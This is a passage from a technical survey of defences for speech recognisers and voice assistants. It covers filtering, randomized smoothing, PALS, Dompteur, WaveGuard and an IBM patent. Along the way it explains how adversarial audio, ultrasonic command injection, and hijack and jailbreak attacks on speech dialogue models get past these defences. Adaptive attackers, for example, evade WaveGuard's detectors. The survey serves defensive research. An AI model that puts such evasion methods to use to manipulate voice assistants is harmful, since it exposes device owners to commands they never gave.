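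Both teams tested smoothing over windows of three and seven samples, as well as downsampling. They call the smoothing a median filter but also describe it as taking an average, so it is unclear which they used. The table shows how many attacks succeeded:

| Attack and target | No filter | 3-sample smoothing | 7-sample smoothing | Downsampling to 12 kHz | Downsampling to 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
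| Occam on Alibaba's service | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| NI-Occam on Cortana | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ZQ-Attack on four services | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

Smoothing and downsampling stopped nearly all of Occam's attacks. But each setting was tested with only ten attempts, so even where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 26 per cent. For the same reason, NI-Occam's fall from six successes to four could be due to chance. ZQ-Attack's results are firmer because they cover ten commands on each of four services, run by Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. The filters stopped very few of its attacks. The services may have changed since 2024, so the rates could be different today.

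Zheng and colleagues add that an attacker who knew the new sampling rate could compensate for the information that downsampling removes. They did not test this on Occam. Compensating would be easy if the perturbation could work entirely at the frequencies that remain, but those frequencies might not always be enough.

ZQ-Attack survived the filters better than Occam even though its perturbations were weaker, so perturbation strength does not explain the difference. On online services, Occam's perturbations were on average 14.4 dB weaker than the original sound (about a fifth of its amplitude), while ZQ-Attack's were 21.9 dB weaker (about a twelfth). On Alibaba's service, three-sample smoothing stopped eight of Occam's ten attacks and none of ZQ-Attack's.

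A more likely explanation is that the perturbations in NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack contain features of real speech, which is how Zheng and colleagues explain NI-Occam's resistance. Listening tests on ZQ-Attack support this. When Fang and colleagues played its recordings to 38 people through a loudspeaker, the listeners reported background speech 15 per cent of the time. Through headphones, they reported it 46 per cent of the time and, after a second hearing, could make out 23 per cent of the commands. Part of what the recogniser transcribes is evidently a faint voice, so a filter that preserves voices will tend to leave it in.

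### Why a demodulated command passes through

The resemblance is much closer for a command injected by ultrasound, because it is recorded as a spoken command at speech frequencies. Once the microphone has demodulated the command, its 1 kHz component is a 1 kHz wave in the samples, just like a 1 kHz component of the owner's voice, and the samples don't record which of the two began as ultrasound. The three-sample mean keeps 95 per cent of the amplitude of both at 1 kHz and 33 per cent at 4 kHz.

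The same is true when the owner and the attacker speak at once. A mean or low-pass filter is linear, so filtering the sum of two signals gives the same result as filtering each and then adding them. If the recording contains the owner's speech *v* and the injected command *u*, then

*S*(*v* + *u*) = *S*(*v*) + *S*(*u*)

Filtering does not change the ratio of command to speech at any frequency the filter lets through. A sharper cutoff or longer window changes how much of each frequency remains, but the filter still scales both sources equally at that frequency.

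A low-pass filter could stop an injected command only by removing frequencies that the recogniser needs, and then the owner's commands would fail too. The assistants that Xia and colleagues tested needed no speech frequencies above 6 kHz, so a filter with a cutoff above that would not stop an otherwise clear injected command.

Median filters and quantization are not linear, so the equation does not apply to them. But they too work only on sample values, so identical samples produce identical results, whatever their source. A median filter removes isolated spikes, and there is no particular reason to expect more of them in a demodulated command than in ordinary speech. Rounding with *q* = 256 moves a sample by at most 128, which can mask a perturbation of 40 but is less than 3 per cent of the peak amplitude of a command that reaches 5,000.

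Chen and colleagues are more optimistic, writing in their review of related attacks that DolphinAttack "can be easily defended by filtering out the ultrasound from voices", but they do not test this. Filtering could work before the sound reaches the microphone, but not afterwards. Even if a faster converter recorded the ultrasound and software deleted a 30 kHz carrier, the 1 kHz tone that the microphone had made from it would remain.

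### Where the copy is imperfect

Real injected commands are imperfect copies of speech, so a filter could affect them somewhat differently from genuine speech. The ultrasonic "Hey" that Zhang and colleagues recorded, for example, was distorted almost to the limit they assumed recognisers would accept. Light smoothing might make a barely recognisable command fail while leaving clear speech intelligible.

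That could shorten an attack's range, but it would also affect an owner who speaks quietly or from across a noisy room, since their voice may also be near the limit. An attacker could compensate by sending a stronger signal or boosting the frequencies that the filter weakens. A laser attacker might not start with this disadvantage, since the microphone in the *Light Commands* experiment reproduced a test tone without noticeable distortion.

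A filter can also remove the distortion and leave the command. A band-pass filter that keeps only speech frequencies would delete much of the trace below 50 Hz that LipRead uses to detect attacks. Downsampling to 16,000 samples a second would remove the carrier that Xia and colleagues' detector uses. A device with such detectors should therefore run them before it filters or downsamples the recording.

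Smoothing might be more useful if an attacker used ultrasound to deliver a small, finely tuned perturbation instead of a complete command, because the perturbation would have to work after the microphone had recovered it from the ultrasound and the filter had smoothed it. But the results for NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack suggest that smoothing would be a weak defence if the perturbation resembled speech.

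The argument here against software filters is based on how they work, not on a measured attack success rate. Chen, Zheng, Fang and their colleagues all tested filters on in-band perturbations. A direct test would be to record the same commands spoken aloud and sent by ultrasound, match the loudness of the recordings, and pass both sets through each filter. The filter would offer no useful protection if the recogniser's accuracy fell by about the same amount for both sets, whereas a much larger fall for the ultrasonic commands would suggest that their distortion makes them more vulnerable to filtering.

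## Adding noise and voting: randomized smoothing for speech

A median or mean filter always changes a given recording in the same way, so an attacker can work out in advance what will survive it. Randomized smoothing adds fresh noise to each of many copies of the recording and combines the model's answers on them. An attacker can still plan for the noise on average. But unlike a waveform filter, randomized smoothing can come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. How much the proof helps against an injected command depends on how large the command is relative to that limit.

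### From votes to a guaranteed radius

The theory applies to classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list, as a keyword spotter does when it decides which of a dozen words someone spoke. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer to a recording *x*. The smoothed classifier *g* gives the answer that *f* gives most often when noise is present:

*g*(*x*) = the answer *c* for which P(*f*(*x* + ε) = *c*) is largest

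Here P stands for probability and ε for Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each sample, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most common answer, A, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that *g* still answers A after any change to the recording smaller than

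R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

The size of a change δ is ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the samples. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius R therefore grows with the noise level and the size of the majority.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers. The noisy copies of *x* form a cloud around it, and a share *p*_A of the cloud gets the answer A. An attacker who adds δ moves the whole cloud. Among all classifiers with the same *p*_A, the one that loses the most A answers has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along δ, the cloud is a bell curve, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) from its centre. If the cloud moves less than that, more than half of it stays on A's side. This agrees with the general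 formula, because with two answers *p*_B is 1 − *p*_A and Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*_A) is −Φ⁻¹(*p*_A).

The proof assumes nothing about how *f* works, so it holds for a neural network of any size. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no radius larger than theirs can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of the input and sets a cautious lower limit on *p*_A and upper limit on *p*_B, accepting a small chance, often 1 in 1,000, that the limits are wrong. Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49 per cent of images against changes of size 0.5, but for only 12 per cent against changes of size 3.

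### How the radius compares with an injected command

Suppose a recording stores its samples as numbers between −1 and 1, σ is 0.01, *p*_A is 0.99 and *p*_B is 0.01. Then

R = 0.005 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.023

The size of one second of audio at 16,000 samples a second is √16,000 ≈ 126 times its average (root-mean-square) level. The guarantee therefore covers changes with an average level of up to 0.023/126, or about 0.00018. An injected command with an average level of 0.05 has a size of about 6.3, which is about 270 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover it.

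More noise would not close the gap. With the same probabilities, a radius of 6.3 requires σ to be about 2.7, more than the largest value a sample can have. The noise would be 54 times as strong as the command, and the classifier would still have to recognise the owner's words in 99 per cent of the noisy copies. Longer recordings reduce the permitted average level, because R limits the total change. Over four seconds, that level falls by half.

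The formula does not depend on the source of a change, so it would also cover a very faint injected signal. But a signal within the radius is at least 54 times weaker than the noise the defence adds, and it could hardly work as a spoken command.

Smoothing might even certify a successful injected command. If nearly all the noisy copies of the recording produce the attacker's command, the vote returns that command with a large majority, and the formula gives a radius within which the answer will not change. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays constant within that radius, not that the owner gave the command. *Position*, a paper on certified robustness and security, describes these guarantees as covering additive perturbations (*Position*, 2025).

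Measured certificates for audio are about as small as the example suggests. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested a keyword spotter with 12 possible answers on 5,074 one-second clips. With σ = 0.01, it gave a correct answer with some guaranteed radius for 92.65 per cent of the clips. The median radius was 0.032, which meant a change 72 dB weaker than the speech, or about a 4,000th of its amplitude. Doubling the noise brought this only to 66 dB. (They scaled every clip to an average level of 1, so their radii compare directly with the example only after allowing for loudness.)

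That median is exactly the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can prove at the chosen confidence level. For at least half of the clips, the number of copies, not the classifier, limited the certified radius. Using 100,000 copies would raise this maximum by only about a fifth, because Φ⁻¹ grows very slowly as *p*_A approaches 1.

Park and colleagues were mainly concerned with what such a radius refers to. A certificate holds in the space where the defender adds the noise. Noise added to the waveform covers changes to the waveform, and noise added to spectral features covers changes to those features, so the two radii are not comparable. On a collection of environmental sounds, smoothing the features seemed better, with 68.42 per cent of clips certified against 65.53 per cent for the waveform, but the two figures refer to different kinds of change. In every version the defender adds the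 noise after the converter, so none of the certificates applies to the ultrasound or light that reached the microphone.

### Why transcripts defeat a simple vote

The number of transcripts a speech recogniser can produce grows exponentially with the length of the speech, and a little noise changes a few words. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable recognisers and noise 15 dB weaker than the speech. Finding the most likely transcript would take thousands of runs.

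One way around this is to skip the vote. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) added noise once and used the resulting transcript. They measured the damage by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. With σ = 0.01, the rate on ordinary speech rose from 10.9 to 20.9 per cent for DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4 to 11.9 per cent for a recogniser built on the Transformer, a newer neural design. With σ = 0.1, it was at least 70 per cent for both recognisers.

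To make the noise less damaging, Olivier and Raj trained the recogniser for one more pass on noisy speech, or cleaned each noisy copy with a speech-enhancement filter that estimates how much of the sound is noise. They then combined the transcripts with ROVER, a program that the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to merge the output of several recognisers.

ROVER lines up the transcripts by the time at which each word occurs and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies give "turn of the hall light", "turn off the hole light" and "burn off the hall light". A vote on whole sentences would be a three-way tie, but ROVER gives "turn off the hall light", which was not among the three transcripts.

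These are the word error rates on ordinary, unattacked speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks:

| Recogniser and defence | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, noise only | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on 100 whole transcripts | – | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER on 16 transcripts | – | 20% | 50% |
| Enhancement and ROVER | – | 14% | 26% |
| Noise training and ROVER | – | 9% | 12% |
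| Transformer, noise only | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, enhancement and ROVER | – | 8.1% | 15% |

Noise training helped most, and with it the lighter noise did not reduce DeepSpeech 2's accuracy. Enhancement helps when the recogniser cannot be retrained. The defence runs the recogniser 16 times for each recording, though a graphics processor can usually do these runs together. ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and Olivier and Raj consider more than 50 transcripts impractical. In one passage they give σ as 0.1 and 0.2, ten times the values in their tables, but the tables must be right, since Żelasko and colleagues' recognisers broke down at 0.1.

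This success on ordinary speech weakens smoothing as a defence against injected commands, because a recogniser that learns to transcribe its owner's speech through the noise will also transcribe the attacker's command. An injected command with an average level of 0.05 is 14 dB stronger than noise with σ = 0.01, which is about the signal-to-noise ratio of much of the speech in these tests.

### How attackers fared against the smoothed recogniser

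Olivier and Raj used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker averaged the calculated effect of a change over 16 random draws of noise at each step and treated the enhancement filter as if it left the sound unchanged. Averaging over the noise instead of ignoring it raised the noise-trained recogniser's word error rate somewhat, from 29 to 34 per cent, when the perturbation was 35 dB weaker than the speech.

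They tested two kinds of attack on 100 recordings. The untargeted attack is meant only to ruin the transcript, using a perturbation of limited strength. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the weakest perturbation that produces a phrase of the attacker's choice. The last column shows how much quieter than the speech this second perturbation was on average, so a smaller number means the attacker needed a louder perturbation.

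| Defence of DeepSpeech 2 | Errors without attack | Errors, untargeted attack 30 dB below speech | Errors, untargeted attack 20 dB below speech | Perturbation needed for a chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 89% | 100% | 27 dB below speech |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 71% | 100% | 16 dB below |
| Noise training and ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 43% | 81% | 14 dB below |
| Noise training and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 46% | 77% | 8 dB below |
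| Enhancement and ROVER, σ = 0.01 | 20% | 46% | 70% | 10 dB below |
| Enhancement and ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 46% | 71% | 5 dB below |

The targeted attack still worked every time, making the recogniser output the attacker's phrase with 4 to 8 per cent of the words wrong. But with noise training and σ = 0.02, the perturbation had to be about nine times as strong as without a defence. Its amplitude was then two-fifths that of the speech, loud enough for anyone in the room to hear.

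Olivier and Raj conclude that their defence withstands all attacks that use inaudible noise. Their results support this for attacks that aim to produce a chosen phrase, but not for untargeted attacks. They estimate that a perturbation more than 20 to 25 dB below the speech is hard to hear, yet at 30 dB the defended recognisers still got over 40 per cent of the words wrong.

This robustness came from the noise and from training with it, and voting contributed little. With noise training and σ = 0.02, the targeted attack needed a perturbation 8 dB below the speech whether or not ROVER combined 16 transcripts. Voting mainly recovered accuracy on ordinary speech, reducing the word error rate from 19 to 14 per cent.

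Results on other recognisers are less encouraging. Olivier and Raj ran targeted attacks only on DeepSpeech 2, which was already an old design. In Żelasko and colleagues' tests, with noise added in training and in use, DeepSpeech 2 got 87 per cent of the attacker's phrase wrong, but their Transformer got only 26 per cent wrong. The attack may explain part of the difference, because the search against the Transformer began with a much larger permitted perturbation.

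Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, tested weaker noise (σ = 0.001) on a recogniser built on the Conformer, a relative of the Transformer. The attacker knew the defence, searched for 500 steps and could change each sample by at most 0.01. Noise this faint hardly affects ordinary speech, but it offered no protection. The recogniser got 41 per cent of the attacker's phrase wrong without noise and 16 per cent wrong with it, so the attack came closer to its goal when noise was added.

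Adding a neural denoiser worked better, provided the team trained it on attacks aimed at the denoiser and the recogniser together. Attacks then failed completely to produce the attacker's phrase, and the recogniser transcribed about three-quarters of the true words correctly. The word error rate on ordinary speech rose from 4.5 to 5.7 per cent. Most of the protection came from training against attacks, and no certificate exists for that training.

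### What Olivier and Raj prove

All the error rates above are test results. Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee for transcripts, by turning the open-ended task into a question with two answers: is the transcript close enough to a given sentence *s*? Let *k* be the largest word error rate that counts as close. If a noisy copy of the recording gives a close transcript with probability at least *p*, and *p* is more than one half, then after any change smaller than

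R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*))

a noisy copy still gives a close transcript more than half the time. This is Cohen and colleagues' theorem with "close" and "not close" as the two answers.

They could not compute a useful certificate in practice because it takes tens of thousands of runs for each sentence, which they call computationally infeasible with a large recogniser on their equipment. They therefore report no certified radius for any recording.

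The guarantee would also be weak for commands, because word error rate ignores meaning. "Turn on the hall light" differs from "turn off the hall light" in one word out of five, an error rate of 20 per cent. With *k* at 25 per cent, the two would count as close under the theorem. A lower *k* makes the probability *p* harder to achieve, especially for recognisers that already get 9 per cent of words wrong on average.

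In the earlier example, with speech at an average level of 0.05, the provable radius corresponds to a perturbation about 49 dB below the speech. At the same noise level, Olivier and Raj's attacks needed much louder perturbations, only 10 to 14 dB below the speech, to produce a chosen phrase. The theorem therefore can't prove most of the robustness they observed, and a stronger attack might reduce it.

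### Smoothing inside a speech-to-speech model

Recent work on certified robustness for speech has mostly covered systems with a limited set of answers. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted randomized smoothing to systems that identify who is speaking and tested it on VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity interviews. Certificates for systems that detect fake voices remain rare, and *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) states that existing methods generally cannot verify robustness to synthetic speech. An injected command poses a similar difficulty because it too is a complete utterance rather than a small addition to one.

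*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) extends smoothing to assistants that listen and talk at the same time and reply to speech with speech. These models don't have to transcribe what they hear. An encoder turns the sound into 12.5 frames a second, each a list of 512 numbers called a latent. A quantiser then replaces each latent with the nearest combination of entries from fixed codebooks, and a language model responds to the resulting codes.

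The PALS method adds noise to both the waveform and the latents during training. The waveform noise follows the masking threshold, the level below which the ear fails to notice one sound because of another. The same threshold is the limit set for the attacker. The latent noise is strongest in the directions in which ordinary speech varies most around a codebook entry. Training rewards the model for giving similar responses with and without the noise. It takes about 1.4 times as long as normal training, compared with 3.4 times for training on actual attacks.

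They tested attackers with full knowledge of the model and the defence, who hid perturbations beneath the masking threshold of a conversation. A hijack makes the model give a response of the attacker's choice, a mute attack silences it, and a jailbreak makes it comply with harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates for perturbations right at the threshold:

| Defence | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | Hijack in a simulated room |
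|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 46.3% |
| Randomized smoothing of the waveform | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| Training on attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% |
| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.7% |

The shape of the noise seems to matter. Hijacks succeeded 13.6 per cent of the time when the latent noise was equally strong in all directions, and 14.9 per cent of the time without the waveform noise. The defence slightly lowered speech quality, from 3.91 to 3.82 on an automatic rating. Another AI model judged whether hijacks and jailbreaks had succeeded, but the mute results came from measuring how long the assistant stayed silent. These are the inventors' own tests on one English-language model, so other models and attackers could give different results.

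The version that produced these numbers adds no noise when in use and has no certificate. Shamsaie and Modarressi distinguish it from a second version, which runs the model on 1,000 noisy latents and takes a vote. To make voting possible, they sort the responses into nine kinds of intent, so the guarantee covers the kind of response but not its wording. They apply Cohen and colleagues' theorem with noise of a fixed shape, so the permitted changes form an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

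This second version certified 47 per cent of decisions at a latent radius of 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius it could certify was 0.616, which required all 1,000 votes to agree. To translate this limit into sound, they estimated how much the encoder magnifies a change, and arrived at a perturbation about 26 dB below the masking threshold. This figure is an estimate, and only the latent radius is proven. Even the weakest attacks they tested were louder, at 20 dB below the threshold, so the certificate covers none of them, as they acknowledge. They also credit Olivier and Raj with certifying transcripts, but that work contains only a theorem and an abandoned computation.

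Shamsaie and Modarressi did not test commands injected by ultrasound or laser, and there is little reason to expect their training to protect against them. The training teaches the model to ignore sounds that a listener would not notice beneath a conversation, but an injected command is often much louder than that in the recording.

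## Removing inaudible content and comparing filtered copies: Dompteur and WaveGuard

PALS trains a speech model to ignore sounds that a listener would not notice. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) deletes such sounds before the recording reaches the recogniser. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes both the original recording and a distorted copy, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ. Unlike a median or low-pass filter, both defences draw on knowledge of human hearing or speech. Both teams tested their defence against attackers who knew how it worked.

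### How one sound hides another

The curve that LipRead's designers used gives the hearing threshold at each frequency in a quiet room. Other sounds raise this threshold, an effect called masking. A loud tone at 1 kHz hides quieter tones at nearby frequencies. A loud sound also hides a quieter one of the same frequency that follows it, because the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. To a much smaller extent, it also hides a quieter sound just before it.

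MP3 compression uses masking to make files smaller. The software divides a recording into short windows and frequency bands, estimates the hearing threshold in each, and discards detail that falls below it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2019) used the same estimates to hide in-band perturbations. The attack searched for a perturbation much as earlier ones did, but confined the changes to times and frequencies where a listener would barely notice them.

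The attack produced the chosen text in up to 98 per cent of cases on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. Preparing a ten-second recording took less than two minutes. In a listening test, people understood the original speech as well as before, and nobody made out the hidden text. The team fed the files directly into the recogniser, so the results do not show whether the attack would work when played through a loudspeaker in a room.

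### What Dompteur deletes

Eisenhofer and colleagues started from the observation that recognisers use sounds people cannot hear, which gives attackers somewhere to hide. Their filter compares the strength *S* of the recording with the hearing threshold *H*, for every short time window *n* and frequency *k*:

M(n,k) = 0 if S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ, and 1 otherwise

Multiplying *S* by *M* deletes every component marked 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Φ is a safety margin in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 30 dB, the filter deletes components up to 30 dB when Φ is 0 and up to 42 dB when Φ is 12. A 12 dB margin is a factor of four in amplitude, and at that setting the filter also deletes some sounds that people can hear.

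A second filter limits the recording to the frequencies of speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues put the human voice at roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz, while the recogniser's input extended to 8,000 Hz. They tried various limits and settled on 200 to 7,000 Hz.

They then trained Kaldi from scratch on filtered speech, a step that separates Dompteur from defences that only clean up an existing recogniser's input. An ordinary Kaldi system's word error rate rose from 5.90 to 8.74 per cent when it was given filtered speech, because it had been relying on some of what the filter removed. The retrained system, with Φ at 0, had an error rate of 6.10 per cent on filtered speech and 6.33 per cent on unfiltered speech, so it had evidently learned to do without the inaudible parts.

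The band limit alone lowered the word error rate by 0.35 percentage points, to 5.55 per cent. This gain may be due to chance, because the test set contained only 42 minutes of speech. That is some 6,000 words at an ordinary reading pace, so the gain would be about 20 words. The team also trained three systems for each setting and reported the best.

### Attacks on the retrained recogniser

For the main test, the team extended Schönherr and colleagues' attack so that it took both filters into account. The attacker knew everything about the system, could make the perturbation as loud as necessary, and fed the result directly into the recogniser. Each of 50 recordings, about five seconds long, had to produce the same short sentence. The table gives the average strength of the perturbation in the attacks that succeeded:

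| Recogniser | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Successful attacks | Perturbation compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB weaker |
| Kaldi, attack not hidden | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB weaker |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB weaker |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | 4.7 dB stronger |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | 7.1 dB stronger |
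| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | 15.6 dB stronger |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the perturbation increased by 24.33 dB on average, to about 16 times its amplitude. This is the difference between the first row and the row for Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded, so the average for Φ = 12 comes from just two recordings. With Φ at 0, when the filter deletes only what people cannot hear, every attack succeeded and the perturbation was only 5.3 dB stronger than in the hidden attack on Kaldi.

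Most of the protection therefore comes from the safety margin, which also deletes some audible sound. The team recommend a margin of at least 12 dB against an attacker this well informed. At 12 dB, the recogniser makes about a quarter more mistakes on ordinary speech than unmodified Kaldi does. At 14 dB, none of the 50 attempted attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, and the team acknowledge that attacks using other recordings or better methods might succeed.

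When the team used the band limit without the masking filter, narrowing the band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz reduced the attack success rate from 18 in 20 to 11 in 20 but made the successful perturbations hardly any louder. The attacker put more of the perturbation into the frequencies that remained.

The attacker could also start from birdsong or music instead of speech. At Φ = 12, five of 50 attacks succeeded with birdsong and three of 50 with music. The perturbation in the music was still 1.9 dB weaker than the music on average. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute this low relative strength to their measure, which favours recordings with large changes in loudness, and report that the results sounded about as distorted as the others.

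### Noticeable instead of impossible

Dompteur aims to make attacks audible so that people notice them. It does not try to prevent every attack, and argues that no defence can, because an attacker who controls the input can always replace it with a recording of the spoken command. A defence that blocked such recordings would also block the owner.

To check this, the team recruited 355 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and asked them to rate the sound quality of altered recordings from 0 to 100. Each set also included the original and a deliberately degraded version. Listeners rated the attacks on Dompteur clearly worse than both the original and the hidden attacks on Kaldi. This is good evidence that the perturbations were audible, especially since the team picked the cleanest successful attacks on the strictest version in the test.

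But the participants were listening for differences and had the original for comparison. Someone who hears a burst of noise from a television may blame the broadcast, and if the room is empty, nobody will hear it. The perturbations also did not sound like the commands they carried. Eisenhofer and colleagues' goal for future work is to force an attacker to change a recording so much that people could hear the hidden words.

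### Comparing two transcripts

WaveGuard works with an existing recogniser without retraining it. It transcribes the recording and a transformed copy, then compares the two texts by character error rate, which is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. If the rate exceeds a set limit, WaveGuard treats the recording as an attack.

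WaveGuard relies on small perturbations being fragile. In one example, a perturbed recording was transcribed as an instruction to open a web page. After most of WaveGuard's transformations, the transcription was close to what the speaker had actually said.

Like word error rate, character error rate does not measure changes in meaning, so a perturbation that changed only "on" to "off" might go undetected. The attacks in the tests either inserted a completely different phrase or garbled the whole sentence.

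Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. Three are variations on familiar filters: rounding each sample to 6 bits, downsampling to 6,000 samples a second and then restoring the original rate, and weakening very low and very high frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of it.

Mel inversion keeps only the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands matched to human hearing. It discards the phase, meaning the timing of each wave within its cycle, then estimates it to reconstruct the waveform. The reconstruction sounds similar to the original but differs in detail.

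Linear predictive coding models how the throat and mouth shape a sound. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the previous ones plus a remainder:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

For each 25-millisecond window, software finds the 20 weights that make the remainder *e* as small as possible. The weights describe the shape of the vocal tract, which distinguishes one speech sound from another. The software then replaces the remainder with random noise and recomputes the sound. A perturbation survives only if it changes the weights, which in effect changes the speech sounds.

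The tests used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and four attacks. Three were meant to produce a chosen phrase, including one hidden by masking and one designed to survive playback in a room. The fourth used a single perturbation to garble any recording. The last column of the table shows how strong the perturbation was, compared with the speech, when an attacker who knew the defence reduced it to guesswork:

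| Transformation | Accuracy, three chosen-phrase attacks | Accuracy, garbling attack | Perturbation that defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 95–99% | 88% | 37 dB weaker than the speech |
| Downsampling | 100% | 88% | 33 dB weaker |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | 99.5–100% | 86% | 44 dB weaker |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 15 dB weaker |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 17 dB weaker |

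Each of WaveGuard's transformations detected nearly all the chosen-phrase attacks by attackers who did not know about the defence. A transformation that raised no false alarms on 100 genuine recordings could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent.

### When the attacker knows the transformation

To escape detection, an attacker has to find a perturbation that gives the same wrong text before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues ran this search against DeepSpeech. Without a defence, the perturbation was 45 dB weaker than the speech. The frequency filter barely changed that, while rounding and downsampling forced the attacker to use a somewhat stronger perturbation. All three filters still failed against perturbations more than 31 dB weaker than the speech, a difference they compare to that between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

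The detector's score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Against the adaptive attack, rounding scored 0.11, because the attacker had made the perturbed recordings so stable that rounding usually changed their transcripts less than those of genuine speech.

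Mel inversion and linear predictive coding withstood stronger perturbations. With the perturbation 29 dB weaker than the speech, Mel inversion still classified 95.5 per cent of recordings correctly and linear predictive coding 86 per cent. They failed completely only when the perturbation was 15 to 17 dB weaker than the speech, or about a sixth of its amplitude, which would be clearly audible. Hussain and colleagues recommend Mel inversion because it also detected the most attacks at very low false-alarm rates. It added about 0.6 seconds of computing to DeepSpeech's 2.5 seconds on the team's processor, assuming the two transcriptions run at the same time.

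The better versions of WaveGuard therefore offer much the same protection as Dompteur. An attack is still possible, but only with a perturbation that people are likely to hear. This evidence calls for caution because it comes from one recogniser and the WaveGuard team's own adaptive attack. Yang and colleagues had also tested their defence, which compares partial and full transcripts, against adaptive attacks, but according to Hussain and colleagues, other researchers later fooled it every time with very little added perturbation.

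### A patent that compares frequency bands

*Secure speech recognition* (Liu, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a patent assigned to IBM, applies transcript comparison to inaudible commands. Its system splits a recording into in-band and out-of-band parts and transcribes each. It then calculates a risk from the two texts and the sensitivity of the target, which might be 1 out of 10 for a smart light and 10 for a lock or alarm system. If the risk is high, the system warns the user and can show the text it found in the out-of-band part.

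By default, the in-band part covers 20 Hz to 20 kHz, the range of human hearing. With this range, the system would catch an attack only if the command were still at ultrasonic frequencies in the recording and a recogniser could transcribe it there. After a conventional ultrasonic attack, the in-band part contains the demodulated command, and the out-of-band part contains almost nothing. If the system finds no sound outside the band, it carries out the request without further checks.

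Liu and colleagues also suggest fitting the band to the user's voice, with 85 to 180 Hz as an example. That range covers only the pitch of a voice. The assistants in Xia and colleagues' tests needed frequencies up to 4 or 6 kHz, so the filter would remove most of what makes a command intelligible, whether it came from the user or an attacker. Pitch might expose an attacker whose synthetic voice is higher or lower than the user's, but an attacker who imitates the user would pass.

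### AudioHijack and changes that sound natural

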